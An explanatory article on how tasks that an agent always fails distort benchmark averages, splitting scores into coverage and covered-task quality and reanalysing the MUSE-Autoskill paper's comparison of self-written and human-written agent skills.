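# Zero-success tasks in agent benchmarks: how they change average scores, and how to tell coverage from quality

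## How a benchmark average is built, and what a task that always fails does to it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps. At each step it runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of jobs, each with a way to grade the outcome, that researchers use to compare agents. Most benchmarks summarize the results as one percentage, an average over the jobs. An agent fails some jobs every time, and each of those counts as a zero in the average. With enough zeros, the average no longer shows whether an agent does well on few jobs or poorly on many. This ambiguity became a practical problem with agents that write instructions for their own later use, as in *MUSE-Autoskill* by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), because such an agent ends up with instructions for some jobs and none for the rest.

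### Tasks, runs and configurations

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *task* roughly as one job with defined inputs and success criteria. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks, the agent receives a problem report from a Python project and has to change the code. It passes the task if the tests that failed before the change now pass and the others still pass.

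A *run* is one independent attempt at a task. Anthropic calls this a trial, and other papers use "attempt", "episode" or "trajectory". After the run, a grader, often a program, assigns a reward from 0 to 1. On many benchmarks the reward is always either 0 or 1.

A model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context, which is the material the model receives at each step. Leaderboards tend to list agents by model name, which leaves out the harness. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, does this too, but warns that "the harness is part of what we measure". Some agents also get *skills*, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load to help with a class of tasks.

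A *configuration* is one model with one harness, one set of added materials (such as skills) and one resource budget. A benchmark score applies to the whole configuration. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings of an agent on scientific tasks. Changing what they told the agent about the task affected its score more than changing the size of the model did.

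*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the configuration being scored even more narrowly, including the exact model weights, the server software version and the device. One of its fifteen configurations completed none of the 24 tasks in the basic condition. Across all conditions, 60 of that configuration's 72 runs ended when the model replied with a tool call in a format that the server software did not recognise. The zeros are real scores for that configuration but very weak evidence about the model.

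### From many runs to one number

Benchmarks usually average the rewards over each task's runs, then average those task means, giving every task the same weight. *APEX-Agents* (2026) does this with 480 tasks and eight runs per task, and describes the result as the probability that the agent passes a randomly chosen task from the benchmark in a single run.

The *all-task score*, the strict version of this average, is the total reward divided by the number of tasks in the benchmark, with failures and missing results counted as zero. Published averages often depart from it. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of 70 tasks on professional spreadsheets with up to five attempts each, leaves out attempts that end in an error, including those that time out at 60 minutes. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, leaves out an attempt if no re-run of it yields a valid grade. *FrontierCS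 2*, however, counts every run without a passing final submission as a failure. Zhu and colleagues likewise treat a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure rather than a missing result.

If a task has five runs, of which two pass, one fails and two time out, its pass rate under the *GDP.xlsx* rule is two out of three, or 67%, because the rule leaves out time-outs. If time-outs count as failures, the pass rate is 40%. If all five runs time out, the *GDP.xlsx* formula divides by zero, and somebody has to decide what score the task gets.

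Whether a task scores zero also depends on the pass mark. On *sudo L7*, an attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion marked crux or critical. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports both a mean score that includes partial credit and a pass rate that ignores it, so a task can have a pass rate of zero but a mean score above zero. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-graded programming-contest runs with the contest winner's result as the pass mark, and 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. With the median human contestant's result as the pass mark, 9% did.

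### Coverage times quality

Now split the tasks into two groups by some condition. The condition might be "the agent has a skill for this task", or "the agent succeeded at least once". *Coverage*, written C, is the share of tasks that meet the condition. The *covered-task score*, Q, is the average over those tasks only, and "quality" will mean this number from here on. Let U be the average over the uncovered tasks, and S the all-task score. With N tasks, of which n are covered, the total reward is n·Q + (N − n)·U. Dividing by N gives

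S = C·Q + (1 − C)·U

and if the uncovered tasks score exactly zero, the second term disappears:

**all-task score = coverage × covered-task score**

When the condition is "at least one success", U is zero by definition, so the all-task score always equals C × Q. For any other condition, evaluators have to check whether U is zero. For example, if the condition is that the agent has a skill for the task, the agent may well solve some tasks without one, and C × Q is then lower than the true all-task score by (1 − C)·U.

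The product is a sensible summary only if zero is the worst possible score. Scores can go lower in a task from Wiedmann and colleagues, where the agent estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. Accuracy is measured by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average redshift and can fall far below that. About 76% of the runs finished, and those averaged −0.109. Counting the unfinished runs as zero raises the average to −0.083, so an agent would improve its average by submitting nothing.

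### Three agents on 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and two agents, A and B, both fail 40 of them in every run. Agent A scores 80% on the other 60 and B scores 90%. Their scores across all 100 tasks are 0.6 × 80% = 48% and 0.6 × 90% = 54%. Including the 40 failed tasks reduces the gap between the agents from 10 points to 6.

One reason to delete the 40 tasks is that they don't help separate the agents. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* includes a measure of how informative a task is, and its value is zero for a task that all the agents fail or all solve. Deleting the 40 tasks for every agent divides each agent's unchanged total by 60 instead of 100, which multiplies every score by 100/60, or about 1.67. The order of the agents stays the same, and B still has 1.125 times A's score, but the differences between scores grow by that same factor.

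The bigger gap is not stronger evidence that B is better. With one pass/fail run per task, B passes 54 tasks and A passes 48, a six-task lead whether the denominator is 100 or 60. McNemar's test, a standard test for comparing two agents, uses only the tasks on which they differ, so it gives the same p-value in both cases.

Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified together solve 91% of its tasks, so only about 9% score zero for all ten. Deleting those tasks would multiply all ten scores by about 1.10. The gap between first and tenth place would grow from 3.6 points to 4.0, and the largest gap between adjacent ranks from 1.4 to 1.5. Dong and colleagues' test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, and that threshold would grow by the same factor.

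A third agent, C, succeeds at least once on 75 tasks. These are the earlier 60 plus 15 that A and B never solve. C averages 75% across all 75.

| Agent | Coverage | Covered-task score | All-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 56.25% |

On the all-task score, the order is C, B, A. If each agent's own uncovered tasks are left out, the order is B, A, C. The order changes only because each agent's score is now averaged over a different set of tasks, and C's set includes many that are excluded from A's and B's. Zhu and colleagues reject a similar comparison in their own analysis for the same reason. Restricting it to runs in which a certain event occurred would have given each configuration a different sample, because whether the event occurs depends on the agent.

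C could also be better than B at the tasks they share. Suppose C passes its 15 extra tasks one time in ten. Those tasks add 1.5 to its total, so the remaining 54.75 come from the 60 shared tasks, a success rate of 91.25%. C would then beat B on both the shared tasks and the full benchmark, even though its covered-task score is 15 points lower. Finding out whether C is better or worse than B on the shared tasks requires the scores for each task, because the averages in the table are consistent with either.

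Agent C also shows the problem with deleting tasks that every agent fails. Adding C reduces the number of deleted tasks from 40 to 25, which changes the rescaled scores of A and B even though nobody reran them. Their all-task scores stay the same because the denominator is fixed.

### Four ways to treat an uncovered task

Every benchmark average depends on a decision about how to count tasks that are uncovered or have no result, even if nobody wrote that decision down. Four such decisions are common. As an example, suppose an agent has skills for 60 of 100 tasks, scores 80% on those 60, and scores 25% on the other 40 without any skill.

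| Treatment | Rule | Score in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Leave the task out of the total and the count | 80% | How well does the agent do where it has a skill? |
| Zero-fill | Count the task as zero | 48% | How much of the whole benchmark does the agent earn through its skills alone? |
| Backfill | Use the agent's score there without the added material | 58% | What would a user get who applies skills where they exist and runs the plain agent elsewhere? |
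| Bounds | Set the unknown results first to failure, then to success | 48% to 88% | Which scores are still possible, given the results in hand? |

Each of the four numbers is a valid measure of something. The mistakes come from comparing agents' scores computed under different treatments, or from using the dropped score to predict the score on the full benchmark. When the coverage condition is a skill, backfill is probably closest to what most users care about, since a task can still be attempted without one. But it requires extra runs with the same model, harness and budget. If the plain agent scores zero on the uncovered tasks, backfill and zero-fill give the same score.

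Bounds are suitable when a result could have been obtained but was lost, for example because a server crashed. If a run still can't be scored after one repeat, Zhu and colleagues report the summary twice, once counting the run as a failure and once as a success. For a difference between two conditions, they count the unknown results as successes in one condition and failures in the other, then the reverse, which gives the widest range the missing results allow. They separately handle tests that don't apply to a task, such as a test of how an agent reacts to an unclear booking confirmation when the task involves no booking. Scoring such a test as zero changes what the average measures.

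*RoboAware* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of dropping that hurts the agent with the gaps, although people usually worry that dropping flatters it. The paper compares robot controllers on ten columns of results. A controller called π0.5 cannot drive the two-armed robot used in the last column, so its overall figure is a mean over nine columns, while most of its rivals have ten. π0.5 averages 9.8%, against 14.2% for a rival called FastWAM. FastWAM is ahead only because of the last column, where it scores 81.9%, by far its best result. On the nine columns that both have, it averages 6.7% and π0.5 is ahead. Zero-fill would lower π0.5's average to 8.8%, which is a fair penalty only for a buyer with a two-armed robot.

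### Zero successes and a success rate of zero

A *zero-success task* is one on which a configuration scored zero in every recorded run. The configuration may still be able to do the task. If its true chance of success is 20% per run, for example, it will fail five runs in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In a benchmark of 100 such tasks with five runs each, about 33 would have no successes.

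How high could the true rate be after n failures and no success? If the rate is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5% and solve for p, and the result is the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general form for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. The same problem arises when an agent has no successes in a few runs, and one should not conclude from those runs that the task is hopeless.

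| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |

Agents are commonly run five times per task, and one that fails all five may still be able to do the task. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration five times per task and looked only at whether the agent finished. In 42% of cases, it finished in some runs but not in others. On their RNA-folding task, 6.7% of the configurations never finished, but five failed runs do not rule out a completion rate of 45% for any one of them.

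The formula assumes independent runs with the same chance of success. Repeating runs with a fixed random seed can break that assumption completely. Zhu and colleagues accidentally duplicated some runs, and the three pairs from the same machine setup were identical down to the last token. Repeating such a run five times gives no more information than running it once. The eight pairs whose two runs used different versions of the graphics driver all diverged.

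Pooling failures across tasks gives a misleadingly low limit on the success rate if somebody chose the tasks because they had failed. For 33 tasks with five failures each, the formula uses all 165 failures and gives a limit of 1.8%. In the benchmark where every task has a true success rate of 20%, the 33 tasks that failed all five runs by chance would get this same limit, though their true rate is about eleven times as high. Fresh runs on those tasks would show whether their success rate is that low.

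More runs narrow the limit but can't show why a task fails. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) audited 639 tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. No agent had ever honestly passed 125 of them. One of these failed in all 33 runs although the task author's own solution passes, so the 9% limit is meaningful as a limit on the average pass rate of the agents that tried it. Another failed in all 18 runs, for which the formula would give a limit of 15%, but infrastructure faults ended every run before the agent had done any real work, so those runs don't measure the agent at all. The audit found only 78 of the 125 tasks to be credible cases of a working task that agents cannot yet do. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that, with current leading models, a 0% pass rate over many runs most often means a broken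 task.

### How much coverage or quality could add

With S = C × Q it is natural to ask which of the two factors holds an agent back. *Headroom* is the number of points the all-task score would gain if one factor rose to a stated level and the other stayed put. Taking 100% as the level:

- coverage headroom = (1 − C)·Q
- quality headroom = C·(1 − Q)

Agent A has 32 points of coverage headroom and 12 of quality headroom. Agent B has 36 and 6, and Agent C has 18.75 of each. Coverage headroom minus quality headroom simplifies to Q − C, so coverage has more headroom exactly when Q is larger than C. An agent can gain the rest of the missing score, (1 − C)·(1 − Q), only by improving both coverage and quality.

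The coverage formula assumes that an agent would score as well on newly covered tasks as on the ones it already covers. That is a large assumption, because uncovered tasks are often harder. If A covered its 40 missing tasks but scored only 20% on them, it would gain 8 points instead of 32, and improving quality on the tasks it already covers would raise its average more.

Wiedmann and colleagues have some evidence on this, though it concerns finished runs rather than covered tasks. They gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With the small and medium models, more time meant that more runs finished but the average score of finished runs fell. With the large model, both rose. The pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every time limit, so the addition of weaker runs that needed more time doesn't fully explain the drop. They suspect that an agent without enough information or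 ability uses the extra minutes to continue with a bad approach until it has something to submit. A forecast that held Q fixed as C rose would have been too high for the small and medium models and too low for the large one.

There is a further catch when coverage means "at least one success". More runs give each task more chances to count as covered (this share is then what people call pass@k, for k runs), and the newcomers are tasks with low success rates. So C drifts up and Q drifts down while their product stays where it was. Take again the agent with a 20% chance on each task:

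| Runs per task | Coverage | Covered-task score | All-task score | Coverage headroom | Quality headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 67% | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 47 points |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 20% | 0.2 points | 79 points |

These are expected values for the same agent in every row, yet the diagnosis changes from "all coverage" to "all quality". With a single pass/fail run per task, Q is 100% for any agent that passes anything, so the diagnosis is coverage regardless of the data. Using a condition fixed in advance, such as whether a skill exists, avoids this shift, but U may then be above zero and has to be measured.

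## Skills an agent wrote for itself: 35 of 51 tasks

MUSE-Autoskill (MUSE) is an agent that turns its own successful runs into skills. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Lin and colleagues reported a score of 87.94% with skills MUSE had written and 68.40% with skills people had written. These scores aren't comparable, because the first is an average over 35 tasks and the second over 51. On the same 35 tasks, MUSE's skills led by only about 3 points. Lin and colleagues also concluded that coverage was the main bottleneck, meaning that MUSE needed skills for more tasks rather than better skills. That is probably right, but wider coverage might add 10 or 12 points to the score, far fewer than the 28 that the simple headroom formula gives.

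### From a successful run to a skill

The tasks come from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies human-written skills for its tasks. Lin and colleagues used 51 of its 94 tasks. The other 43 tend to need more complicated software environments and may be harder. Each run had its own isolated container, and a program graded the files the agent left behind from 0 to 1. The model was GPT-5.5 throughout.

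In phase 1, MUSE attempted each task five times without skills. If at least one run succeeded, it distilled the best run into a skill. In phase 2, it attempted the same task five more times with that skill loaded. The skills' main files had a median of 326 lines, compared with 146 for the benchmark's human-written skills. Only 9% came with automated tests, which a skill had to pass before MUSE could add it to its library.

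Phase 1 produced skills for 35 of the 51 tasks. The average scores that Lin and colleagues list for those 35 tasks add up to 3,077.9 percentage points. Dividing this sum by 35 gives the quality, 87.94%. Dividing it by 51 gives 60.35%, which equals coverage times quality (35/51 × 87.94%).

The other 16 tasks had no successful run, so there was no skill to run in phase 2. Lin and colleagues scored each of them as zero, which they label "0.0% by definition". This is legitimate, but these zeros don't measure how well a skill for those tasks would have worked, because nobody tried one.

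One of the 16 tasks, grid-dispatch-operator, should have received a skill under the stated protocol. MUSE scored 20% on this power-grid optimization task without skills, the equivalent of one pass in five runs. Lin and colleagues nevertheless list it among the tasks with no successful run, and it counts as zero in the 60.35%.

### The comparison with human-written skills

Lin and colleagues described 68.40%, MUSE's score with human-written skills, as a "human-skill ceiling" that the agent's own skills exceeded by 19.5 points. Their paper also includes the figures for a fair comparison, on the 35 tasks with a MUSE skill. On those tasks, the agent scored 76.9% without any skill, and human-written skills added 7.9 points, bringing the score to about 84.8%. MUSE's own skills scored 3.1 points higher than that.

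The average score with human skills on the other 16 tasks is 32.5%. All 51 tasks total 51 × 68.40 = 3,488 points and the 35 total 35 × 84.8 = 2,968, which leaves 520 points for the 16. Adding up the individual task scores gives the same result.

| MUSE's skills | 35 tasks | Other 16 tasks | All 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 1.25% (derived) | 53.19% |
| Human-written | 84.8% (derived) | 32.5% (derived) | 68.40% |
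| Written by MUSE | 87.94% | 0% (assigned) | 60.35% |

Human-written skills are ahead by 8 points over the full set. They add 15.2 points to MUSE's 51-task score, and 9.8 of those points come from the 16 tasks for which MUSE could not write a skill (derived). The 87.94% excludes those 16 tasks.

MUSE's 3-point lead on the shared tasks comes almost entirely from one task, flink-query. Without it, the lead is 0.3 points over 34 tasks. Across all the shared tasks, MUSE's skills did better than the human-written ones on 8, worse on 7 and equally well on 20. The flink-query task is to write a program that sorts activity records from Google's computing clusters into sessions, using the data-processing system Apache Flink. MUSE passed one run in five without a skill, none with the human-written skill and all five with its own. Two other agents, Codex and Hermes, also fell to zero on this task when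 they received the human-written skill, so the problem probably lies in that skill.

Even with flink-query included, the differences vary so much from task to task that the lead has a standard error of about 5 points (derived). The data are compatible with anything from a 7-point deficit to a 13-point lead. The 8-point lead of human skills across all 51 tasks is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of about the same size if one treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population of jobs.

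Two later papers give other all-task comparisons on SkillsBench. *SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested MUSE's method on 87 tasks with two other models. MUSE's skills scored 53.3% and human-written ones 59.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, and 43.2% and 51.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gaps of 6 and 8 points are close to the 8-point gap in the first MUSE paper, which makes it less likely that the original result was luck. They don't show whether MUSE scored lower because it had fewer skills or worse ones.

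But an automatic method can beat human-written skills on an all-task average. *Skill∞* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly revises skills for specific tasks, reports average scores of 60.7% with its own skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with no skill. This lead is also uneven, with the automatic skills ahead in four of the benchmark's eight domains, including mathematics by 52 points, and behind in three.

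On 17 of the 35 tasks, the agent already passed every run without a skill, so no skill could improve the result (derived). Those 17 tasks contribute more than half of the points behind the 87.94%, which is another reason not to read it as a grade for MUSE's skills. The skills raised the average from 76.9% to 87.94%, or 11 points. They raised the score on 11 tasks, left it unchanged on 21 and lowered it on 3. The worst case was hvac-control, where MUSE scored 80% with no skill, 100% with the human-written skill and 20% with its own.

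### How much wider coverage would add

Lin and colleagues based their conclusion about coverage on MUSE's high score where it had a skill and zeros where it had none. With C = 35/51 and Q = 87.94%, the headroom formulas seem to support that conclusion. Covering all 51 tasks at the current quality would add 27.6 points to the all-task score, while perfect quality on the 35 covered tasks would add 8.3, so coverage would matter more than three times as much as quality.

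The 27.6 depends on MUSE scoring 87.94% on 16 tasks that it almost never solved in phase 1. Human-written skills also exist for those tasks, and with them MUSE averaged 32.5%. If MUSE's own skills did as well as the human-written ones, covering the 16 tasks would add 10.2 points (16 × 32.5 / 51) instead of 27.6.

That leaves coverage only slightly ahead of the 8.3 points from quality. But this second comparison is unfair in the other direction, because it assumes perfect scores on the covered tasks and only human-level scores on the uncovered ones. If MUSE's skill instead matched the human-written skill on the seven covered tasks where it did worse, the all-task score would rise by 4.5 points. Even 4.5 may be too high, because some of those seven deficits are probably bad luck.

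| Change (all gains derived) | Gain in the 51-task score |
|---|---|
| The 16 uncovered tasks reach 87.94% | 27.6 points |
| The 16 uncovered tasks reach the human-skill score | 10.2 points |
| The 35 covered tasks reach 100% | 8.3 points |
| Covered tasks catch up with human skills where they lag | 4.5 points |

With human-written skills as the standard for both, the potential gain from improving coverage is still about twice that from improving quality. Lin and colleagues' ranking therefore still holds, but the difference is much smaller and the ranking is less certain.

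Some evidence suggests that 32.5% is too pessimistic for the uncovered tasks. Four of the covered tasks had exactly one pass in five runs in phase 1. With the skills that MUSE distilled from those successes, its average on the four tasks rose from 20% to 85%, while human-written skills brought it to 65% (derived). So when MUSE solves a hard task even once, the resulting skill can be very effective on that task. The score with human-written skills also depends on the harness. On lake-warming-attribution, a task about the causes of rising lake temperatures, MUSE scored zero with the human-written skill, but Codex scored 100% and Hermes 80% with the same skill and the same model.

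However, nine of the 16 tasks stayed at zero for MUSE even with a human-written skill. If MUSE's own skills brought the other seven to 87.94% and did nothing for those nine, the gain would be 12 points. To gain close to 27.6 points, MUSE's skills would have to succeed on nearly all the tasks where the human-written ones failed completely, as happened on flink-query.

All of these gains also require MUSE to write the missing skills, and under this protocol it must solve a task at least once before it can write a skill for it. More runs in phase 1 would help with some tasks. A task that MUSE solves 10% of the time has a 41% chance of qualifying for a skill in five runs and a 65% chance in ten runs.

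Lin and colleagues suggest writing partial skills from failed runs, in which some steps may have been useful. Results from *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggest this may be difficult. They had a model write skills from sets of runs with success rates from 0% to 100%, then tested the skills on new tasks from three benchmarks. The skills written from failures alone were consistently the worst. Failures were still useful alongside successes. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the best skills came from sets made up mostly of failures, which exposed invalid actions and dead ends.

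Wang and colleagues built skills from documentation, code repositories and other public sources, which doesn't require the agent to have succeeded before. These skills raised the pass rate by an average of 19.9 points over no skill across four configurations and 87 tasks, about as much as human-written skills did. If that holds up, the lack of a successful run in phase 1 limits MUSE's method more than it limits automatic skill writing in general.

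### What selection by prior success does to the scores

Lin and colleagues used the five runs of phase 1 both to determine which tasks got a skill and to calculate the no-skill score against which they measured the skill's effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, calls this circular analysis. In its example, researchers sort brain cells by their activity before a treatment and then measure each group's change from that same starting point. Even if the treatment does nothing, cells that happened to be quiet at first appear to become more active, and those that happened to be active appear to become less so.

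For MUSE, the effect makes the skills look less helpful on the 35 covered tasks. A task was included only if it had at least one success, so tasks with lucky runs are overrepresented. For instance, tasks with a true success rate of 20% average about 30% over five runs once those with no successes are excluded. A skill that raised the true rate from 20% to 30% would then appear to have done nothing. This effect alone would therefore make the 11-point gain on the covered tasks an underestimate.

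Conversely, some of the zeros on the 16 uncovered tasks may be bad luck. Without skills, Codex, which uses the same model in a different harness, had a 20% pass rate on three of them, including grid-dispatch-operator. The model can therefore solve those three tasks, though MUSE may still be unable to.

The number of tasks with exactly one pass gives a rough idea of how much bad luck there was. If a task's true success rate is p, the chance of exactly one pass in five runs is 5p(1 − p)⁴. The chance that it fails five runs and then passes a sixth is p(1 − p)⁵, which is less than a fifth as large. MUSE had five tasks with exactly one pass in five runs: the four covered ones and grid-dispatch-operator. One more run of every task should therefore produce, on average, no more than about one pass among the tasks that had none. That is worth up to 2 points on the 51-task score, and it means fresh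 no-skill runs on the 35 covered tasks would average up to 3 points less than 76.9%. These limits are loose because five tasks is a small count.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured the same thing directly with a small coding agent, which failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions then made 664 more runs on those 83 tasks. Ten of those runs passed (1.5%), spread over seven tasks. The paper treats these passes as what the unmodified agent would also have achieved with more runs, so it doesn't credit the modifications with solving seven new tasks.

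Selection also explains why zero-fill and backfill give almost the same score for MUSE. A task lost its chance of a skill when the agent scored zero on it without one, and backfill puts that same zero back. The uncovered tasks averaged 1.25% without skills, all from a single pass on grid-dispatch-operator. Using those no-skill scores instead of zeros raises the all-task score from 60.35% to 60.74% (derived). With fresh no-skill runs, the backfilled score might reach about 62.7%, using the 2-point limit above. If the skills had been missing for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on how many MUSE could store, the difference could have been large, because the agent averages 53.19% without skills over the full set.

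Lin and colleagues used both treatments in the first version. When they gave MUSE's skills to Hermes, they filled in the 16 uncovered tasks with Hermes's no-skill scores, but they scored those tasks as zero for MUSE itself.

The circularity is easy to remove by measuring the baseline on runs that weren't used to choose the 35 tasks. Five more no-skill runs per task, 255 in all, would provide that baseline and also show how many of the 16 zeros were due to bad luck.

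### Testing a skill on the task it came from

MUSE used each skill only on the task that had produced it, a problem that extra baseline runs would not solve. For example, the skill for adaptive-cruise-control, a task about designing a car's speed controller, contains the control equation and tuning advice, which would be useful for other controllers, but also the file format that this task's grader expects. With this skill, MUSE went from 40% to 100% on the task, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the general advice and how much from the task-specific details. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting on the same task may overstate the gain. They also found that some of the skills contain file names, folder paths or ranges of numbers copied from the original run.

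This has the opposite effect to the lucky baseline, and the effect may be much larger. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six methods of automatic skill writing on six benchmarks, keeping the test tasks separate from the training tasks used to write each skill. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved the agent's score on their training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of those 21 kept their whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. In the worst case, the gain was 15 points smaller on the new tasks. The skills that carried over badly tended to contain the kind of detail that Lin and colleagues found in theirs. In one case, an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one became an instruction to always create one. The agent's score rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on the new ones.

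Piao and colleagues used a different model and test sets of only 17 to 40 tasks, so their figures can't be used to correct MUSE's 11-point gain. Their skills also had to serve many training tasks at once, whereas each of MUSE's had to fit only one, so MUSE's skills had even more room for details that work nowhere else. For somebody who needs the same job done every week, a retest on the same task is the right test, so MUSE's gain is directly relevant. Somebody with a new but similar job would need to know how the skills do on tasks MUSE had not seen when it wrote them, which the first version of the experiment did not measure.

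## The same experiment on 75 tasks, with three agents and a transfer test

In July 2026, Lin and colleagues published a revision of the MUSE paper that corrects the unequal comparison in the first version. On the 47 tasks for which MUSE wrote a skill, its skills now score 85.24% and human-written skills score 81.17%, a lead of 4 points instead of 19.5. Over all 75 tasks, human-written skills lead by 6 points. Two more agents, Codex and Claude Code, write their own skills in the revision, and a fourth, Hermes, is tested with the skills from each of the three. Every agent runs on GPT-5.5, so the differences between them come from the harness, the skills and chance.

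### New tasks and new rules

| | First version (May 2026) | Revision (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 51 | 75 |
| Agents that write skills | MUSE | MUSE, Codex, Claude Code |
| Operational failures | Drop the run | Count the run as zero |
| Tasks without a skill | Zero for MUSE, no-skill score for Hermes | Zero for every agent |
| Comparison with human-written skills | 35 tasks against 51 | The same 47 tasks, and all 75 |
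| Role of the covered-task score | Evidence that MUSE's skills beat human ones | Diagnostic only |

An operational failure is a run that breaks instead of producing a wrong answer, for instance because its container crashes. Dropping such runs can inflate the score of an agent that tends to crash on hard tasks. Counting them as zero prevents that but also penalises an agent for the occasional faulty server.

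Under the new set-up, MUSE's score fell from 68.40% to 59.67% with human-written skills and from 53.19% to 46.95% without skills. The tasks and the rules changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 8.7-point fall with human-written skills. Either could explain the whole fall. If the new set includes all 51 original tasks and MUSE still averages 68.40% on them, an average of 41% on the 24 added tasks would explain it (derived). If the added tasks are no harder than the old ones, operational failures in 13% of the runs would explain it.

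The added tasks are probably harder. Lin and colleagues chose the original 51 because every agent could complete them without container failures, and they warned that the excluded tasks might be more difficult. But complicated environments are also more likely to break, so the harder tasks may lower the average through crashes as well as difficulty. Scoring the July runs on the original 51 tasks under each rule would show how much the rule change affects scores on those tasks.

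Hermes's score with human-written skills fell more than MUSE's, dropping 13.2 points from 61.21% to 48.02%, although both agents faced the same new tasks and the same new rule. Either Hermes does worse than MUSE on the added tasks or more of its runs break, and the average can't be used to tell which.

### How much of each gap between agents is coverage

Each agent's all-task score is again coverage times quality, because tasks without a skill count as zero.

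| Agent, with its own skills | Tasks with a skill | Covered-task score | All-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 47 of 75 | 85.24% | 53.42% |
| Codex | 47 of 75 | 75.83% | 47.52% |
| Claude Code | 44 of 75 | 75.45% | 44.27% |

The gap between two agents then splits into two parts that add up to the whole:

- coverage part = (C₁ − C₂) × the average of Q₁ and Q₂
- quality part = (Q₁ − Q₂) × the average of C₁ and C₂

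MUSE and Codex have the same coverage, so their 5.9-point gap is all quality. Codex covers three more tasks than Claude Code, which explains 3.0 of the 3.25 points between them, and quality explains 0.2. The gap between MUSE and Claude Code is 9.15 points, of which 3.2 are coverage and 5.9 are quality (all derived).

In this experiment, coverage explains most of one gap and none of another, so a general claim that coverage matters more than quality doesn't fit these three agents.

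The 5.9-point difference may not be all quality, because two agents can cover the same number of tasks without covering the same tasks. In the no-skill runs of the first version, MUSE and Codex each scored above zero on 36 of the 51 tasks, but only 34 of those were the same (derived). For example, MUSE passed jax-computing-basics, a task about a library for numerical computing, in all five runs, and Codex failed it in all five. If the two sets of 47 tasks in the revision also differ, part of the 5.9 points comes from which tasks each agent covers. Comparing the agents only on the tasks they both cover would remove that part.

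The coverage difference between Codex and Claude Code could be luck. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of ten tasks in any one run, it will fail an average of 3.3 of them in all five runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so two equally good agents could easily end up three skills apart. More attempts before skill writing would help to settle this, but more runs with the finished skills would not, because they don't change how many tasks are covered.

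Lin and colleagues also found that rewards varied less from run to run with MUSE's skills than with those of Codex or Claude Code. The higher score explains some of this, because results on a pass/fail task vary most when the agent passes half the time and less as the pass rate approaches 100%.

Another problem is that the covered-task score reflects both the skill and the harness. MUSE had the best no-skill score of the four agents, so it might have beaten Codex on these tasks even if their skills were equally good. Comparing the skills alone requires running them all in the same harness, as the transfer test does.

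### Why the winner changes between 47 tasks and 75

MUSE's skills score higher than human-written skills on the 47 tasks they cover but lower over all 75, because the other 28 tasks have human-written skills and no MUSE skills. With human-written skills, the scores add up to 75 × 59.67 = 4,475 percentage points over all 75 tasks and 47 × 81.17 = 3,815 over the 47 covered tasks. That leaves 660 for the other 28, or about 23.6% per task.

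| Tasks | MUSE-written skills | Human-written skills | Effect on the human-skill lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 covered | 85.24% | 81.17% | −2.55 points |
| 28 uncovered | 0% (assigned) | 23.6% (derived) | +8.8 points |
| All 75 | 53.42% | 59.67% | +6.25 points |

Human-written skills score poorly on the 28 tasks, but they still gain more there than they lose on the other 47. They would have tied overall with an average of 6.8% on the 28.

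Both leads are uncertain. The first version's 3-point lead on covered tasks had a standard error of about 5 points. If results vary as much from task to task in the revision, its 4-point lead on 47 tasks has a standard error of a little over 4 points, so the true difference could well be zero. The 6.25-point lead over all 75 tasks is not much more certain by itself, but it is consistent with the 6-to-8-point leads that human-written skills had in the earlier all-task comparisons.

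Compared with no skills, MUSE's own skills raised the average score over the 75 tasks by 6.5 points, and human-written skills raised it by 12.7. All of the 6.5-point gain must come from the 47 covered tasks, so the gain on those tasks was at least 10.3 points (derived). The selection effects described for the 35 tasks also bias this gain.

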